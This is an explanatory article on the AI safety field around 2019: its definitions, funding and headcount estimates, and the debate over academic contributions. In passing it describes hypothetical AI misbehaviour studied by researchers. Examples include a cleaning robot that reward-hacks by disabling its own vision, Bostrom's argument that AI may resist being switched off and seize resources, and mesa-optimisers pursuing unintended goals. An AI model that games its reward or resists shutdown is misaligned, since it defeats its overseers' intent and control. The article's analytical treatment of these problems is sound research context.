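# AI safety around 2019: who funded it, who did the research, and whether governments and large firms stayed out

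## What AI safety meant in 2019 and how the field had grown

AI safety is work meant to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. Part of it is engineering systems that do what their designers intend, even in situations the designers did not foresee. Another part concerns the rules and institutions under which companies and states develop and use AI. The worry is older than the field. The mathematician I. J. Good supposed that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, which would make it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it stayed docile. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces the subject from such speculation to the 2000s, when a handful of people began to reason about it using decision theory, and then to the research field that grew up after 2014.

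By 2019 the field of AI safety included dozens of groups at universities, charities and a few companies, and a small number of private donors paid for most of the work. The usual account is that governments and large firms had largely stayed out. How accurate this is depends on which work counts as "AI safety", a term that people in 2019 did not all define the same way.

### Three uses of the term

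In its narrowest use, AI safety meant reducing existential risk from advanced AI, which is the risk that a future system causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. That system was usually assumed to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or something beyond it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) defines the whole field by the long-term risks of creating AGI. Much of the technical work in this scope is called AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Early counts of funding also used the narrow scope. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. The total excluded near-term AI policy and computer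 scientists who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons.

A wider use of the term included systems that companies were already selling or testing, such as image classifiers and driverless cars. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote about accidents, meaning unintended harm from poor design. They thought accidents could be studied without bringing in superintelligence, and that discussions that included it tended to lose precision. They listed privacy, fairness and security as related topics. Looser usage counted all of these as safety, with robustness (a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or hostile) and fairness (it does not discriminate) as the central concerns. People in 2019 often described the split as between near-term issues, such as bias and crashes, and long-term issues, the harms they expected from much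 more capable systems.

The field also included AI governance, the study and making of the rules, institutions and policies under which people develop and use AI. Burden describes social and political scientists entering the existential-risk field in the years after 2014. Some wanted governance remedies for a technical problem, such as norms against publishing potentially dangerous models. Others had concluded that AI could cause a catastrophe without any technical error, through misuse or its effect on nuclear stability. The early budget counts covered only part of governance, since AI Impacts included long-run strategy research and excluded near-term policy.

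Whether work on adversarial inputs counts as AI safety depends on how the field is defined. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a machine-learning system get it wrong. In 2016 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published a paper on such attacks by people who cannot see inside the target system. If AI safety includes the robustness of present systems, the paper plainly belongs to it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later devoted a brief to adversarial examples in its series on key concepts in AI safety. Under AI Impacts' rule, the paper adds nothing to the total unless its authors belonged to a project that described itself as AI safety. Amodei and colleagues cite the paper under the topic of security.

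Even alignment specialists were unsure where to put such work. In *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, a survey talk he gave as a doctoral student at Berkeley, Shah said that research on adversarial examples seemed pretty relevant, but he left it out of his map of the field because he could not see where it fitted. Yet one of the main remedies on that map is adversarial training, in which a second system or a team of people looks for situations where the first system behaves badly. The narrow scope therefore depends on the researchers' stated purpose rather than their technique. This is an awkward basis for a count, because two laboratories may run much the same experiment for different reasons.

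### From two organisations to more than fifty

On the narrow scope, the field was tiny in 2014. AI Impacts found that two organisations did almost all of the work, on combined spending of about $1.75 million. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded it in 2000, under another name, to build safe advanced AI himself, but it later worked only on the safety problems. The other was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had set up at Oxford in 2005. FHI worked mainly on "macrostrategy", large questions about humanity's long-run prospects. MIRI had a focused mathematical agenda with little emphasis on deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), although deep learning had driven most advances in AI since 2012.

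Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, brought together a decade of argument about an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Its case rests mainly on two claims. The "orthogonality thesis" is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, so a more intelligent machine won't necessarily be kinder. "Instrumental convergence" is that some intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off, help with almost any goal. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The best plan for that goal is to turn the whole Earth into a paperclip factory and prevent anyone from interfering.

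Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and the press covered it widely. Burden says only that this publicity may have contributed to the later growth in research and funding. That caution seems right, because deep learning was producing striking results in the same years and would have drawn attention to the risks of AI anyway.

In January 2015 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015) announced that Musk, one of its advisers, had given $10 million for a research programme under the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity in Boston. Most of the money was to go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. Six months later Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, named 37 research teams, chosen from almost 300 proposals, that would share about $7 million over three years. Kumar (2015), in FLI's fuller announcement,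 *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, called the programme the first of its kind. The grants took time to affect research because universities take months to pass money on. AI Impacts assumed that the teams spent nothing in 2015 and a little over a third of their grants in 2016.

One FLI grant supported Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The other authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and Stanford, and the paper was an attempt to give machine-learning researchers safety problems on which they could run experiments at once. It illustrates five of them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

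- The robot knocks over a vase because that is the faster way to clean (negative side effects).
- Its reward is for a room in which it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision (reward hacking).
- It has to treat stray sweet wrappers and stray telephones differently, but its designers can ask the owners only now and then whether anything is missing (scalable oversight).
- While trying out mopping strategies it puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
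- What it learned in an office turns out to be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

Some of these problems are harder to solve than they look. A penalty for any change to the environment would protect the vase, but a robot trained on that penalty would also resist changes that other people make. It works better to compare what the robot does with what would have happened had it done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing isn't safe when a robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

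Amodei and colleagues distinguished their approach from the work at FHI and MIRI, which had not dealt much with modern machine learning. Others did not keep this distinction. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, which defines the field in terms of AGI, calls *Concrete Problems* the field's landmark paper.

By 2016 AI Impacts counted more than 50 organisations with explicit AI safety programmes. That figure probably overstates the field's size, since the FLI teams must account for a good part of it and many of those were small university projects. Larger centres followed. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, and the Centre for the Future of Intelligence was starting up at about the same time. Ought, a San Francisco group that studied how to break hard questions into parts that people can check, and the AI Safety Camp for newcomers both began in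 2018. Strategy and policy work grew more slowly than technical work in the years AI Impacts covered, perhaps because it was less clear how to train for it.

### What AI could do in 2019, and what the researchers worked on

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, or program that learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text. It could produce passages that an inattentive reader might take for human writing. OpenAI at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse, then released it later that year. AlphaStar, from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat professional players at StarCraft II, a strategy game that hides much of the opponent's position, though its direct connection to the game software gave it some advantages over a person using a mouse and screen. Neither system could do the other's task with any skill. Most AI was similarly narrow, with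 a separate model for each task, and language models were only beginning to look like an exception.

Researchers on existential risk were therefore preparing for a kind of machine that none of them could test, and much of their work was conceptual. Shah found that nearly all of them agreed that people should have a sound technical reason to expect powerful AI systems to be beneficial, and that people did not yet have one. They disagreed a good deal about other questions.

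Much of the work concerned the specification problem, which is that nobody can write down the right behaviour for every situation. In "value learning", researchers tried to have the system infer what people want from their demonstrations or feedback. In one formal version, the assistance game, a person knows the goal but cannot state it, and the machine has to work it out while helping. A machine that is uncertain about its goal has reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off, since their wish to do so is evidence that it has been doing badly. The drawbacks are that this approach takes heavy computation and needs a good model of how human behaviour relates to human preferences, which the social sciences have not supplied.

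A system that learns from people also seems limited to the level of its teachers. "Iterated amplification" and "debate" were two proposals for getting past that limit. Roughly, both were meant to train a system to approximate the judgement a person would reach after thinking for an extremely long time.

A newer concern was called mesa-optimisation. Training searches for a program that scores well, and it may find one that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. That goal fits the training tasks but may differ from the intended one elsewhere. In Shah's example, a program trained on noughts and crosses then plays Connect Four and still tries to get three in a row. Interpretability, which means understanding what happens inside a trained network, would help with nearly all of these problems but would not solve any of them alone. MIRI worked on the theory of agents that are part of the world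 they reason about, and other researchers worked on ways to penalise a system for having large effects of any kind.

### Effective altruism and the value of an extra dollar

Most of the private donors behind this work had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good with a given amount of money or time. Its members compare problems as different as malaria, factory farming and AI by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, expresses these three factors as quantities. Coefficient Giving, a major AI safety donor called the Open Philanthropy Project in 2019, devised the framework with help from staff at FHI, one of the field's two oldest institutions.

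The quantity a donor wants is the good that one more dollar does. That is hard to estimate directly, so the rule splits it up:

**good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness**

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

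Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves good done per extra dollar. The last factor depends on the size of the field, so for people who chose causes this way, a low budget estimate was close to an argument for giving. If a field spends $10 million a year, close to AI Impacts' forecast for AI safety in 2017, another $1 million is an increase of 10%. If it already spends $40 million, the same $1 million is an increase of only 2.5%. If each 1% increase in resources solves 0.01% of the problem, the donation solves 0.1% of the problem in the smaller field and 0.025% in the larger one. With importance and tractability unchanged, a donor who believes the field spends $10 million should expect the gift to do four times as much good as a donor who believes it spends $40 million.

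The algebra is valid whatever the returns to spending are, but the example also assumes that tractability stays fixed as the field grows. This implies that returns diminish roughly logarithmically, so going from $10 million to $20 million achieves as much as going from $40 million to $80 million, at a quarter of the cost. If returns were constant instead, the extra $1 million would solve the same share of the problem in either field. Tractability, as the formula defines it, would then be four times higher in the larger field, and neglectedness alone would not help the donor choose between them.

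80,000 Hours argues that returns diminish because people take the best opportunities first, but accepts that they might increase at very small scales. AI safety in 2014 was about as small as a research field gets, so its returns could have been increasing. Neglect is also a good sign only when others have neglected a problem for bad reasons. Few scientists work on the causes of ageing, for example, partly because many think the problem is very hard. The movement's explanation for the neglect of existential risk was that society gives too little weight to future generations, which is a claim about values as well as budgets.

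A narrowly defined problem also tends to look better on this rule than a broad one, and 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person could exploit this. It usually counts only "direct" effort, by people consciously working on the problem, though indirect effort can be substantial. It suggests, for example, that most progress against ageing has probably come from general biomedical research. Tractability is supposed to correct for this, because doubling direct effort will solve less where others have already tried many of the promising approaches. A donor who measures neglect by the narrow budget total therefore has to judge tractability using the same narrow scope, taking into account work already under way and funded by others, such as that of Papernot's group.

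## How much was spent and how many people did the work

Estimates of yearly spending on AI safety around 2019 vary widely. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put spending on reducing the risk from AI at between $10 million and $50 million a year. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated $40 million for 2019. The budgets of five well-known research groups add up to less than $10 million for that year. These totals differ mostly because people counted different things at different times. There was little disagreement about how much any particular organisation had.

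### Spending from 2014 to 2017

The earliest series of spending figures is in a guest post that Sebastian Farquhar wrote for AI Impacts in February 2017. He found that spending roughly doubled each year, from $1.75 million in 2014 to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. He forecast $10.5 million for 2017.

Farquhar counted only explicit AI safety work. If only part of an organisation's work qualified, he estimated that share from its list of projects and counted the same share of its budget. His totals are therefore smaller than if he had counted whole organisations, which matters when comparing them with later estimates.

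He also tried to count money in the year when people did the work it funded. He assigned 37% of FLI's $7 million in grants to 2016, which comes to about $2.6 million, or two-fifths of that year's total. If he had counted all $7 million in 2015, when FLI announced the grants, the totals would have been more than $10 million for 2015 and about $4 million for 2016. Spending would then have appeared to fall by more than half instead of doubling.

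Companies did not publish what their safety researchers cost. Farquhar asked some of those researchers, and others outside the companies, how much time went on safety. He then assumed a cost of $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing, for each full-time equivalent (one person's full working time, or the same amount shared among several people). He thought that DeepMind had three or four full-time equivalents at the end of 2016, most of them recent arrivals, and that OpenAI and Google Brain had around one. Five full-time equivalents would cost $1.5 million a year, so even a large error in the rate would not have changed the total much.

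The meaning of the $300,000 figure is less clear. Several researchers moved from charities and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI in 2016. Under Farquhar's method, a lightly funded researcher who joined OpenAI counted as roughly ten times as expensive, which raised the field's total spending even if the researcher's work stayed the same. He allowed that a researcher might be ten times as valuable at DeepMind as elsewhere, but we can't tell from the budget total whether that is true.

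Farquhar forecast spending of $10.5 million for 2017, which he called "a very loose guess". He wrote less than two months into the year and had not asked the new university centres how fast they could hire. He also left out a research centre that Yoshua Bengio was planning and the next round of FLI grants. Later writers often give the forecast as $9.09 million. Most of the difference probably comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, a charity that ran workshops on reasoning. It had not published its plans, so Farquhar assumed $1 million for it, but only in the charts that show how the money was distributed. The $10.5 million is the total on one of those charts. Without the assumed $1 million, the total is $9.5 million, which is still about $0.4 million more than $9.09 million.

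### The $40 million estimate for 2019

Todd's $40 million figure appears in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?*, which divides about $416 million of yearly giving among the movement's causes. AI received 10% of the total, and global health 44%.

He began with the grants database of Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, and averaged its awards over 2017, 2018 and 2019, with minor adjustments. He guessed that other donors gave $30 million a year to all long-term causes and to maintaining the effective altruism movement, and divided this among the causes based on his impressions. He left out Open Philanthropy's running costs and donors who did not give as part of effective altruism. He had not checked the figures with the people involved and asked readers to treat them as extremely rough.

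Todd used an average because Open Philanthropy often commits money for three or five years and records the whole sum in the first year. In a companion post, 80,000 Hours explains that this made 2017 look unusually high, partly because of a grant to OpenAI. But two of the awards were so large compared with the rest that averaging over three years did not smooth them out.

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years (*OpenAI general support*, 2017). In January 2019, it recommended $55 million over five years to launch CSET (*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*). The two awards total $85 million, or $28.3 million a year averaged over three years. They make up about 70% of Todd's total for the whole field, unless his minor adjustments changed them.

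Averaging treats the two grants differently. A three-year grant made at the start of a three-year window comes out at its true yearly value, so OpenAI's $10 million a year is about right for 2019. The Georgetown grant ran for five years, and dividing it by three overstates it:

| Part of the 2019 estimate | Awards averaged over three years | Grants spread over their own term |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
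| CSET at Georgetown | $18.3 million | $11.0 million |
| Everything else | $11.7 million | $11.7 million |
| Total | $40.0 million | $32.7 million |

Even $11 million is probably too high an estimate of CSET's first-year spending, because a new think tank takes time to hire staff.

The smaller awards fit easily within the remaining $11.7 million. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, after a grant of $500,000 in 2016. It also funded doctoral students, with $1,245,000 for the 2018 class (*Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*) and $2,325,000 for the following year's class (*Open Phil AI Fellowship*). The *Grants Database* of Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, lists $1,111,000 for safety research at Berkeley in December 2019. Together these awards add about $2.8 million a year to the average, which excludes a $1,333,333 grant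 to Ought because it was dated January 2020.

It is also debatable whether the two big grants should count as AI safety spending. The OpenAI grant was general support for a company that did safety research but also capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able. CSET was set up to study emerging technology and national security, and in 2019 it worked mainly on near-term questions about AI. Farquhar would have counted only part of OpenAI's costs and, because he excluded near-term policy, might have counted very little of CSET's. Todd counted both grants in full. His total is a fair measure of how much the movement's donors were committing to the category labelled "potential risks from AI". Later readers have often used it as a measure of how much people spent on safety research in 2019, for which it is poorly suited.

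### Adding up the budgets

Another estimate of the total starts from what organisations spent. In 2019 MIRI spent $6.0 million, the Center for Human-Compatible AI $2.0 million, Ought $1.0 million, AI Impacts $0.316 million and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research group, $0.25 million. Together they spent about $9.6 million, nearly as much as Farquhar had forecast for the entire field two years earlier. The four groups other than AI Impacts had spent about $5.8 million in 2018, so their spending rose by almost 60% in a year.

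The five budgets total $9.6 million, about $30 million less than Todd's figure. Grants to OpenAI and CSET, neither of which is among the five, account for $28.3 million of the difference. Without those grants, Todd's figure is $11.7 million. I would not make too much of how closely this matches the five budgets, because the two sums cover different recipients. For example, Todd's figure includes fellowships for doctoral students, which the five budgets do not, and those fellowships were not restricted to safety research.

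The total for the five organisations excludes several others, including FHI, FLI and CSER. CSER spent about £0.8 million in the 2018–19 academic year, but only part of that belongs in the count because it also covered pandemics and other global risks. Regranting, which is passing one donor's money on to other recipients, can inflate a total through double counting. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supported university groups, gave away about $1.6 million in the year to November 2019, including $600,000 to MIRI. Adding those grants to MIRI's $6.0 million budget counts the $600,000 twice.

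Company teams account for little of the gap because Todd, apart from including the OpenAI grant, left out company spending on safety, as the five budgets do. That spending has to be added to both totals. If DeepMind and OpenAI had ten safety researchers each in 2019, they cost $6 million at Farquhar's figure of $300,000 per researcher. Adding this brings the five budgets to about $16 million, and including CSET at $11 million brings them to about $27 million, still without FHI and the smaller projects.

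Actual spending in 2019 was therefore probably between $15 million and $30 million, depending mostly on how much of CSET counts as AI safety. Ord's range of $10 million to $50 million includes this but is too wide to help a donor much, since under the neglectedness rule a gift looks five times as valuable if spending was $10 million as it does if spending was $50 million.

### How many people worked on it

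In 2017 80,000 Hours put the number of people working on the problem at fewer than 100. The figure lasted well. As late as 2022, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* gave 100 full-time researchers as the generally accepted order of magnitude, before arguing for a higher number. It also lists several earlier counts, which are easier to compare side by side with Todd's figure for 2019:

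| Year | Number | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 30 | Researchers in AI safety groups, as Todd recalled in 2022 |
| 2019 | 430 | Members of effective altruism working on AI, from a survey |
| 2020 | About 50 | Full-time technical researchers, according to Vox |
| 2021 | Fewer than 100 | Full-time technical alignment researchers, from a presentation |
| 2022 | About 300 | Full-time technical researchers, including independent ones |
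| 2022 | About 100 | Full-time researchers on governance, policy and strategy |

The higher count for 2022 covers more organisations than the 2021 count, and about 80 of the people in it were independent researchers, academics outside the listed groups or participants in training programmes, so the field did not triple between the two years.

Todd's estimate of 430 people stands out, and it comes from a different kind of evidence. In the 2019 survey of effective altruists, respondents reported which problems they were working on and rated their engagement with the movement from 1 to 5. They could name several problems, so Todd scaled the answers to add up to 100%. AI's share among those at level 5 was 18%, which he multiplied by an estimate of about 2,300 highly engaged people in the whole movement.

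In October 2021, 80,000 Hours added a correction saying that the 2,300 people were those at levels 4 and 5 together, not at level 5 alone as Todd had written. The companion post agrees, giving about 2,315 people at levels 4 and 5 and about 6,500 at level 3 or above. The table with the 430 still has the old label. Todd had also looked at the answers from level 4 and found them very similar to those from level 5, so perhaps 430 people at levels 4 and 5 worked on AI, and fewer at level 5 alone.

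Many of the 430 were not full-time researchers, since people studying for a degree or organising events could also say they were working on AI. In the movement's 2020 survey, about twice as many people were building skills and connections for later as were prioritising immediate impact. If that ratio held for AI in 2019, about 140 of the 430 were prioritising immediate impact, which is much closer to the counts of researchers. This is only a rough check, because the ratio covers the whole movement and comes from a different year. The figure of 430 also leaves out anyone who worked on AI safety without belonging to the movement.

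*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* estimates that the number of technical researchers grew by about 28% a year, assuming that each organisation added the same number of researchers every year from its founding to 2022. Working back at that rate from 300 technical researchers in 2022 gives about 140 in 2019.

The update, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), assumes more simply that every organisation has always had its present number of staff. On that assumption, the listed organisations that existed in 2019 had about 130 technical and 210 non-technical workers in total. Both figures are probably too high. The model gives DeepMind 30 technical safety staff from 2010 onwards, although Farquhar could find only three or four at the end of 2016, and it gives the Centre for the Governance of AI 40 people from 2018. One reader who had been in the field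 in 2015 thought that at most 30 people worked on existential risk from AI at the time, compared with about 50 in the model, and the author accepted that the model was wrong. Another reader pointed out that the model implied more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, whereas the earlier count had implied fewer than 50.

The evidence fits about 50 to 140 people doing technical work full time in 2019. If there was one person on governance and strategy for every three on technical work, as in the 2022 count, the whole field had roughly 70 to 190 people. "Fewer than 100" therefore reasonably described the technical researchers but perhaps not the whole field. The midpoint of the whole-field range, 130 people, is also fairly consistent with spending of $22 million, which would come to about $170,000 per person, including offices, computing and support staff.

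### The comparison with capabilities research

People who gave these numbers usually compared them with the much larger effort to make AI more capable. 80,000 Hours later estimated that around $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, while companies and others spent billions on making AI more capable. Even $2 billion would be about 40 times the amount spent on reducing those risks.

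The best-known single sum from 2019 is the $1 billion that Microsoft agreed to invest in OpenAI. It is 25 times Todd's estimate for the year and about 100 times the five research budgets. These comparisons give only an idea of scale, because the investment, like the Georgetown grant, was a commitment and not a year's spending, and because some of OpenAI's money paid for its safety team.

The ratio of capabilities to safety is more extreme for people than for spending, and the definition is even looser. In 2022 Todd counted over 100,000 researchers working on AI capabilities and about 100 on safety, or 1,000 to one. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* calls the capabilities figure far too high and would include only researchers who push the state of the art forward. If one in twenty of Todd's 100,000 did that, the ratio would be 50 to one.

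All such ratios also use a narrow definition of safety work and a very broad one of capabilities work, so a researcher on adversarial examples would be missing from the 100 people counted under safety but could easily be among the 100,000 counted under capabilities. There is no serious doubt that the imbalance was large, but a precise ratio depends on how such researchers are classified.

### Money and people since 2019

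By 2024, the main funders' grants for AI safety came to about $111 million. Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $13.2 million. The US National Science Foundation and OpenAI each contributed about $10 million through special programmes. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants on behalf of individual donors, gave $4 million, and several smaller sources supplied the rest.

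Not all of this is comparable with Todd's $40 million, which left out government and company money. Open Philanthropy and the two funds gave about $81 million in 2024, twice his total for 2019. Without OpenAI and CSET, his total falls to $11.7 million and the increase is nearly sevenfold. That comparison is slightly skewed because it excludes the large awards from 2019 but not from 2024. There may also be slight double counting, since some of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy.

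The cost of the companies' own teams again has to be added to the grants. In 2025 Anthropic had about 40 technical safety researchers, DeepMind about 30 and OpenAI about 15. According to a 2023 estimate, each such researcher cost $400,000 a year at DeepMind and $600,000 at the other two. On those figures the three teams cost about $45 million a year. Adding the 2024 grants brings the total to roughly $155 million a year, five to ten times the $15 million to $30 million spent in 2019.

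Giving has probably risen since. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. AI safety had received about 12% of its money up to 2023. The same share of $1 billion would be $120 million, but the share may well have changed.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts 604 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, or about 1,100 in all. The technical total is at least four times the 140 at the top of the range for 2019. It is also about double the 300 counted in 2022, though part of that rise comes from a longer list of organisations. The non-technical total is harder to compare with 2019 because it includes broad research centres and government bodies that did not exist then, such as the European AI Office with 50 people. Among the research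 centres, the Centre for the Future of Intelligence is counted as having 25 people, of whom perhaps a quarter work on risks from very advanced AI.

The technical count may be too low. It covers people at organisations known for AI safety, so it misses many Chinese groups and academics who do similar work without calling it AI safety. One reader thought that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Another noticed that each revision had raised the numbers for past years, and inferred that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher than the present count, or 900 to 1,200 technical workers in 2025.

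The fitted growth rates are 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. If those rates held for another year, AI safety would have about 730 technical and 650 non-technical workers in 2026. Capabilities research may be growing faster. A reader of the 2025 analysis noted that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and estimated that the capabilities field was growing 30% to 40% a year. If that is right, technical safety researchers have become a smaller share of all AI researchers, even though their number has multiplied.

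## Safety-relevant research that the estimates left out

The spending and staff estimates for 2019 leave out useful research by people who did not describe their work as AI safety. Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, tried to estimate its value in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). He concluded that academics in neighbouring areas contributed an amount of at least the same order of magnitude as the self-described field. He was confident that their contribution was notable, but not in his particular numbers.

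### Leech's estimate

Leech counted anything that helps people control AGI as AI safety, whatever the researcher intended. One side of his comparison was the self-described field, meaning organisations such as FHI and MIRI, the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and independent researchers. Universities hosted perhaps a third of this work, and he excluded that third from the academic total to avoid counting it twice. His lists of people in this field varied widely in length. One had 37 full-time researchers who posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, another had about 110 researchers who had published in 2019, and a raw count had 778 names, though he thought many of these people were inactive or worked on existential risk more generally.

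For the academic side, he used a taxonomy that Andrew Critch and David Krueger had published in 2020. He picked areas from it in machine learning, robotics and game theory where most researchers had no link to effective altruism, including parts of algorithmic fairness and "safe handovers", the problem of building systems that let people take back control. He thought the clearest case of useful overlap was transparency, which means letting people see what a trained system has learned. Transparency helps developers improve present systems and make them safer, and it was a core mechanism in six of the 11 alignment proposals that the researcher Evan Hubinger had recently summarised.

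The argument holds only if at least some work on current systems carries over to AGI. Leech also offered a weaker version, which requires only that the work help in some way, perhaps by drawing people into the field. One example was DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna's list of AI systems that had found loopholes in their goals. Leech had found the list useful when talking to sceptical specialists.

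He then estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and used a formula for the share of their work that was relevant:

**relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)**

- C = share of AI work that is on capabilities
- S = share of AI work that is on short-term safety
- CS = share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety
- SL = share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety

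Multiplying this share by the number of academics gives the number doing relevant work. Leech then applied an 80% discount, so five units of neighbouring work count as much as one unit of explicit work on AGI. This deliberately harsh discount allows for the paperwork, the pressure to publish quickly and the conformity that people in the self-described field disliked about universities.

SL appears in both halves of the formula, so the result is proportional to it. Leech accepted that if short-term and long-term safety are separate problems, SL is close to zero and so is the academic contribution.

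Leech put ranges for the four shares into an online calculator and told readers to replace them with their own. An illustrative example of the discount assumes that 90% of AI work is on capabilities and 2% on short-term safety, that 5% of the capabilities work overlaps with short-term safety, and that 10% of short-term safety work carries over to long-term safety. It uses the middle of Leech's range for the number of academics. The second discount, 98%, comes from a reader who thought that a researcher's ignorance of existential risk might reduce the useful work by anywhere from 10% to 98%.

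| Step | 80% discount | 98% discount |
|---|---|---|
| Academics working on AI | 93,500 | 93,500 |
| Relevant share | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| Academics doing relevant work | 608 | 608 |
| Equivalent number of explicit safety researchers | 122 | 12 |

With the 80% discount, the academics match a self-described field of 50 to 140 full-time technical researchers. The 98% discount leaves a fiftieth of the work's value instead of a fifth, so the academics add only about a tenth to the field.

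Leech called his interval "vast" and warned readers not to trust the averages. He put more weight on the low end, which stayed above zero even though he had left out companies, other disciplines and the policy influence of professors. But a low end above zero gives his claim little support, because a product of positive percentages is always above zero, however pessimistic they are. The low end would support his claim only if it were close to the size of the self-described field.

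As a rough check, he looked for mainstream research that was clearly relevant to alignment, and easily found some. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program works out someone's goals from their behaviour, came from academic research between 2004 and 2016. Adversarial training dates from 2015. Stanford had a "Center for AI Safety" that worked on many of the topics on his list without mentioning AGI or alignment. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gave the post one of its monthly prizes. Its reviewer praised the reasoning but was unsure what to make of the conclusions.

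### The dispute over the discount

Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that he put a weight of about 30% on Leech being roughly right. He thought it more likely that the discount should be larger, because alignment probably needs focused attention and people with other goals will seldom help with its core problems. Two researchers can both study robustness, for example, while only one of them works on the part that matters for AGI.

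Shlegeris suggested estimating the value of each side's output directly and inferring the discount from that. He guessed that the self-described field did about 70% of all the work, weighted by value. If that field has 100 researchers, as in the worked example, the 608 academics would together produce as much value as 43 of them, which implies a discount of about 93%.

Even by Shlegeris's guess, 30% of the useful work happens outside the self-described field. To count all useful effort, a donor would multiply the field's size by 1.4 using his guess, or by two if work inside and outside the field contributes equally. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty about the field's own budget, for which Ord's highest figure was five times his lowest.

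Shlegeris counted nine academic contributions over two decades among Leech's examples. He pointed out that Leech himself had rated two pieces of work by the self-described field in 2019, including the work on mesa-optimisation, as more significant. Leech answered that the nine were only the ones he had happened to come across.

They also disagreed about supervision. Leech thought universities had the senior researchers that the self-described field lacked. Shlegeris had the impression that most people doing safety research at universities had advisers who didn't have very smart thoughts about long-term alignment. Leech replied that he had been assuming general research skills transfer fairly well to alignment, and that this might be another source of the disagreement.

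Other readers questioned whether one number could describe the academic contribution, because research that helps safety can also speed up capabilities. One reader thought that most mainstream work either favoured capabilities or left the balance unchanged, whereas nearly all work in the self-described safety field favoured safety. Leech had also cautioned that an additional academic would probably advance capabilities more than alignment.

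In the discussion, Leech quoted an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel that shows how hard the two effects are to separate. A cleaning robot rewarded only for removing dust might throw away dusty valuables or rip open a cushion to get at the dust inside. Nobody would want such a robot, so a company has a strong commercial reason to solve this small alignment problem. Garfinkel took this as good news. Leech also saw a possible drawback. The solution might be good enough to sell the robot but too weak for more powerful systems, and it might help companies build those systems sooner.

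A total can also hide a shortage in one area of research. The shortage matters less if people are working on a substitute, as with debate and iterated amplification. But alignment and robustness are complements, so even a great deal of work on robustness cannot make up for too little on alignment.

Explainability, a large academic subject, shows why a single discount may be too crude. A reader who was helping hospitals to deploy AI in radiology agreed that companies had enormous incentives to make their systems robust, but he thought that more than 90% of explainability research revealed very little about how a model works inside, and so had no relevance to existential risk. Leech knew that his subfields were not equally relevant but did not know how to weight them. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch assesses how much each area might help to reduce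 existential risk.

The same disagreement came up in the discussion of *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a later post urging the field to become a respected academic subject. One commenter argued that Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computation inside a network. Another participant replied that university researchers had produced SHAP and LIME, two of the best-known methods for explaining a model's predictions. Both claims can be true, but if the radiology reader was right about the popular methods, SHAP and LIME are little evidence of progress on the problem Olah was working on.

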